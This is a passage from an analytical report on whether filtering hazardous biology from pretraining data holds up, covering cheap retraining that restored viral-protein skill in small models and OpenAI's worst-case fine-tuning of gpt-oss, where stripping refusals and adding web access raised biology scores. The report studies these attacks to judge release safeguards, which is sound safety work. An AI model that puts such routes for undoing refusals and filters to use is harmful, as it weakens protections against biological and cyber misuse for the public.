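| 8 and 35 million | Under $0.15 | No clear loss to restore |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | No clear loss to restore |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

Retraining slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins, but by much less than it improved their predictions for viral ones. Recovery was also uneven. On some individual laboratory experiments, the retrained models still differed from their twins by up to 0.136, more than the average loss at 3 billion weights.

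Even so, the recovery seems real. The protein models recovered on both tests, and sooner on the more practical one, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical models caught up only at predicting papers. When the team trained a recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart on the same laboratory measurements, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins they hadn't trained on.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is "moderately effective" but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data. They suggest that the cost of retraining, which rises with model size, could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That seems a long way off, because a model with 30 billion weights would still need less than $800 of computing if the cost rose in proportion to size. The team also tested only one kind of retraining and thinks cheaper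 methods may exist.

Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so O'Brien and colleagues' argument that good training text is harder to get than computing offers little reassurance about protein models. The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this exclusion reasonable for protein models but perhaps not for other kinds.

One response is to control the data as well as the models, as *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The protein results offer some support for this. When a filter removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly at those and stayed about as good at the rest, so controlling a narrow set of data might have little effect on models' other abilities. But controls would be more effective for unpublished sequences than for those already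 in public databases.

All of these tests measure general skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how a change in scores relates to a person's ability to cause harm. The $80 cost of restoring a model's scores therefore isn't the same as the cost of a dangerous capability.

### Does retraining get relatively cheaper as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that their larger models needed less retraining on medical text, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of retraining needed grew with model size when they tested how well models predicted hidden amino acids. They had expected larger models to need fewer tokens (here, amino acids) to recover. Larger models did improve faster with each update, but they started further behind unfiltered models of the same size, which more than offset their faster improvement.

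The two results may not conflict, because retraining as a share of pretraining depends on both amounts. Rathi and Radford's larger models were pretrained on proportionally more text, whereas all the protein models had the same amount of pretraining. Suppose a model four times as large needs three times as many retraining tokens to recover. The share would triple if both models had the same amount of pretraining, but it would fall by a quarter if the larger model had four times as much pretraining data.

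The protein figures fit this explanation. When model size increased a little over fourfold, from 150 million to 650 million weights, the tokens needed increased roughly two to four times. Had the pretraining data grown in proportion to size, the share would have stayed about level or fallen, much as in the medical experiments. This argument appears in neither study, and it isn't conclusive. The gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models was still widening when pretraining stopped, so a larger model with more data might also have needed more retraining.

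The evidence for a growing share is also weaker at the top of the range. The team checked the largest model's recovery at only four points. That model may have needed anywhere from about a quarter fewer tokens to about 40% more than the model with 650 million weights. On the mutation test, it probably did need more.

The total compute needed for retraining matters more than its share of pretraining compute in judging how well a safeguard holds. Pretraining compute grew about 900-fold from Rathi and Radford's smallest model to their largest, so retraining the largest could take a much smaller share and still use more compute. In the protein models, both the share and the total rose, but the total was still small.

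### Improvement without viral data

Most of the retraining supplied what the filter had removed, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could recover the missing knowledge. But in one side experiment, the team trained the largest model with the broadest filter only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, then tested it on viral proteins.

Further training without the excluded viral sequences raised the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. On a separate set of viral experiments, it closed 33% of the gap.

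The 63% looks less impressive when both models get the same training. The unfiltered twin also improved and finished 0.091 ahead. The published figures imply that it started about 0.116 ahead, so the gap narrowed by only about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's gain was general improvement that an unfiltered model would also show.

The corpus contained no viral proteins or close relatives of them, so the filtered model was probably making better use of what it had learned about proteins in general. Reinforcement learning on a related task might have a similar effect, but this experiment is only a rough guide because its training gave the model measured values to learn from.

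These models also couldn't reason their way to an answer, because they produce probabilities without writing out intermediate steps. The study therefore can't show how much a language model might work out about a filtered subject. Viral sequences would probably be hard to reason about anyway, since they record what evolution happened to produce. Models trained on most other viruses still did worse on the families that a narrower filter had removed, so even closely related data was a poor substitute.

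## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave the model further reinforcement learning in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, then compared the results with other models and with human experts. This is the nearest public case to a developer trying to restore capabilities weakened by data filtering. The model was far more capable than the research models in earlier studies, OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data, and the extra training was mainly reinforcement learning. But OpenAI designed the test to help decide whether to release the weights, not to measure the effect of the filtering.

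### What OpenAI said about its filter

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. The worst-case test used the larger one. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data with the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

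In the model card, OpenAI didn't say how many documents the filter removed, how much hazardous text it missed, or how much ordinary biology it discarded by mistake. These omissions matter because the corpus was so large. For example, if one in every million tokens in a 5-trillion-token corpus is hazardous text that the filter missed, the model still trains on 5 million hazardous tokens.

Halving a dataset is also much milder than filtering a subject out. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the level of exposure that led to success was ten times the level that led to failure. A model trained on half the usual amount of biology has probably still learned plenty.

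### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with models people could already use, and tested how much further training could raise its scores. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

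This assumes a generous amount of computing power. OpenAI says the original training run took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost about $8 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for a high-end chip. The imagined attacker might have been able to afford a similar amount, so a lack of expertise restricts them to further training at least as much as a lack of money does.

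OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 below High, so if the retrained gpt-oss scored no better than o3, that would suggest it was below High too.

The other comparison was with three downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This comparison mattered more to OpenAI than it had for earlier releases, because the company could not withdraw the weights once it had published them. If equally capable models were already available, releasing another would add less risk.

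### Higher scores in biology

The table shows how the retrained model did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. A "strong expert" scored at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for a consensus of experts | Between the two, and one point above o3 |
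| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek's model |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts, clearly above the other open models |

The model scored below o3 on every test except the one covering obscure practical knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level, even after the extra training.

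Some of the biology scores rose a great deal during that training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and being able to look up outside information. On the test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts. Much of that gain came from a change in the model's willingness to answer rather than from a revived capability.

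The two tests on laboratory errors are more informative, because even the released model rarely refused to answer them. OpenAI aimed part of the extra training at this weakness, but the model still scored below the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with access to the web. But according to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio rated the retrained model below o3 in overall reliability and depth after a wider assessment that included longer practical tasks and manual probing.

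The retrained gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the three Chinese models, though often only slightly. The released version had less of an advantage, and without outside information it scored close to or below at least one of the other open models on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. They hadn't retrained the Chinese models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss would add.

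### Little change in cybersecurity

Hacking is largely a skill that improves with practice, whereas biology depends heavily on factual knowledge. Success at hacking is also easier to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a contestant must exploit a flaw in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, and a computer can confirm the answer at once. Reinforcement learning should therefore suit such tasks well.

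Further reinforcement learning raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on simulated networks, where they had to chain several steps together. No model completed any of those scenarios unaided.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons why further training on cybersecurity made little difference. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Outside information helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from weak hacking skills. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such general skills, so a bit more training in one subject did little to improve them.

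The model had some rare successes for reinforcement learning to build on. OpenAI's main cybersecurity measure was pass@12, the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts. By extending the curve of success rate against number of attempts, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. In the mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning often made similarly rare successes much more frequent. It may have failed here because the practice material was too narrow. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and left out some important skills.

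Biology improved more than cybersecurity, even though it relies more on facts and one might expect reinforcement learning to help more with skills that come from practice. This is weak evidence that facts are easier to revive, because the gains in biology came mostly from the model's willingness to answer and from information outside the model, and neither helped much in cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity results also provide little evidence about filtering. OpenAI describes filters for weapons-related subjects but doesn't mention removing material on hacking, so the model had probably learned that subject normally.

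The low scores do not mark a lasting limit either. Thinking Machines recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic reported its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A computer can check whether an attack on such a flaw works, so developers can create as much practice as their budget allows. Checking a new claim about a virus may take weeks in a laboratory. If a developer filters both hacking and virology from pretraining, reinforcement learning therefore seems more likely to rebuild the hacking skill.

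### Did the filter make any difference?

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology pretraining data OpenAI hadn't halved in the same way. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but after they trained it not to refuse, using the same method as for gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well.

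OpenAI's researchers conclude that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect. They also suggest a more hopeful reading, that if twice as much biology data in pretraining didn't help o4-mini, an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. But elsewhere in the paper they say that restoring the filtered-out documents, which they didn't try, might bring gains that reinforcement learning alone did not.

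The two suggestions are compatible, since doubling ordinary biology data is different from restoring specific hazardous documents. But the o4-mini comparison then tests the effect of halving the biology data, not the effect of the filter. OpenAI doesn't say in the study whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter. If it did, the comparison can't show the filter's effect.

There are at least three explanations for the similar scores:

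- The filter and the halving may have left most of the relevant biology in place.
- They may have removed useful knowledge, and later reinforcement learning or general reasoning may have made up for it.
- The model may have lacked the knowledge and found it elsewhere during the tests.

Only the second would mean that reinforcement learning had undone a filter. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have needed an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained for their much smaller models. o4-mini can't serve as that comparison because it may differ from gpt-oss in size, design and training as well as in its biology data.

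The worst-case test also started too late in the model's training to measure the full effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, on a broad range of coding, mathematics and science problems. If reinforcement learning revived any thinly learned biology, much of this could have happened before the test began, and the "before" scores would already include it. A proper test would start from a copy of the model saved at the end of pretraining.

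Outside information can also supply facts that a filter removed. OpenAI gave its own models web access on some of the biology tests but tested the three Chinese models without it. This is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could do, and it makes the finding of little added risk more conservative, because most differences in the test conditions favoured gpt-oss. But it also makes it hard to tell what the filter did to the knowledge in the weights.

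The biology tests don't measure rare successes, either. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took its most common answer, which brought no improvement. This method can miss thin knowledge. If a model gives the right answer in 10 of 100 attempts and the same wrong answer in 40, the wrong answer is chosen, but reinforcement learning would still have ten correct answers to reward.

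Researchers could run the missing comparison on smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues released a family of models that differ in how strictly the training data was filtered and at which stage, including copies saved before mid-training. Researchers could give several of these models the same reinforcement learning in a harmless subject related to the filtered one. They would learn more about filtering this way than from another test of a single finished model, though models of that size might be too weak to benefit much from the training.

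### Outside reviewers and the unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It improved the training where the model was weakest, added a test based on unpublished laboratory procedures and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

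METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight and partly addressed a ninth, which was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High.

The ninth request concerns the exercise's main conclusion. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert score in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was the test on errors in published laboratory procedures, so that conclusion might depend heavily on this one test. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The reviewers also recommended dropping the test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that no other test gave the same information and that removing it would leave a major gap.

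When first asked for its criteria, OpenAI said it decides holistically, considering test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how close either model was to High.

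OpenAI wanted recommendations from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's review also left out some possible routes to harm. For example, a biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the retrained model.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the paper and an earlier draft, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

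In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explains that it didn't let outsiders repeat the test because the training needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have. It considered a review of its methods more useful than a weaker repetition. It offers to pay outside assessors but says that payment never depends on what they find. This is a reasonable answer to the practical problem, but OpenAI still trained the model, ran most of the tests, set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

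A critic could also object that written tests can't rule out High capability, whoever runs them. Laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to put into words, and a novice's difficulties may have little to do with the questions an expert finds hard. Wallace and colleagues concede that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for important steps, and that some of the results are noisy. The tests could also overstate capability, since a model might score well and still be of little use in the laboratory.

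### Worst-case tests and disclosures since then

The clearest later example of a worst-case test is Thinking Machines' study of Inkling, a model it released on July 15, 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities, alongside its own safety tests and tests by four outside organisations. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also accepted that such a finding isn't enough by itself, and considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

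NVIDIA, which also offers Inkling, says the evaluations included versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Suppressing refusals reveals what a model already knows, so it is a weaker test than training the model to become better at a dangerous subject. The gpt-oss results show why developers need to report the two tests separately.

Thinking Machines released its next model, Inkling 2 Small, more gradually. The company first offered the model only through its own service and planned to publish the weights after outside safety testing (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, November 5, 2026). By December 1, Amazon (2026) was listing Inkling 2 Small among the open-weight models it compared with its own new release, Ergo.

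Meta said less about its testing when it released a model with 816 billion weights in October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reports extra safety training after pretraining and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement mentions neither a pretraining filter nor a worst-case training test, although it refers readers to a model card and promises a fuller evaluation report.

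The models used as reference points in 2025 are now old, and an open model that only matched o3 would no longer be near the frontier. In August 2025, the best models in OpenAI's study still trailed experts at finding laboratory errors. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 and found that it exceeded every expert score on its fixed tests of biological knowledge. The tests differ, so comparing these results doesn't directly measure progress.

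Open models have also advanced. Amazon reports that Ergo outperformed GPT-5.5 on its private set of practical tasks. This shows how quickly the standard for "no worse than existing open models" can rise, though it doesn't mean Ergo knows as much biology as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one released, open models could reach High without any single release looking like a large step.

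Public information about filtering is still limited. Thinking Machines calls the use of pretraining data to reduce dangerous capabilities an open research question. On the day it released Inkling, it also published its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which has a section on the types and amount of training data. This kind of information can help outsiders understand what a model trained on, but judging a filter also requires an estimate of what it missed. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are unusually concrete, but even they don't isolate the effect of the filter.
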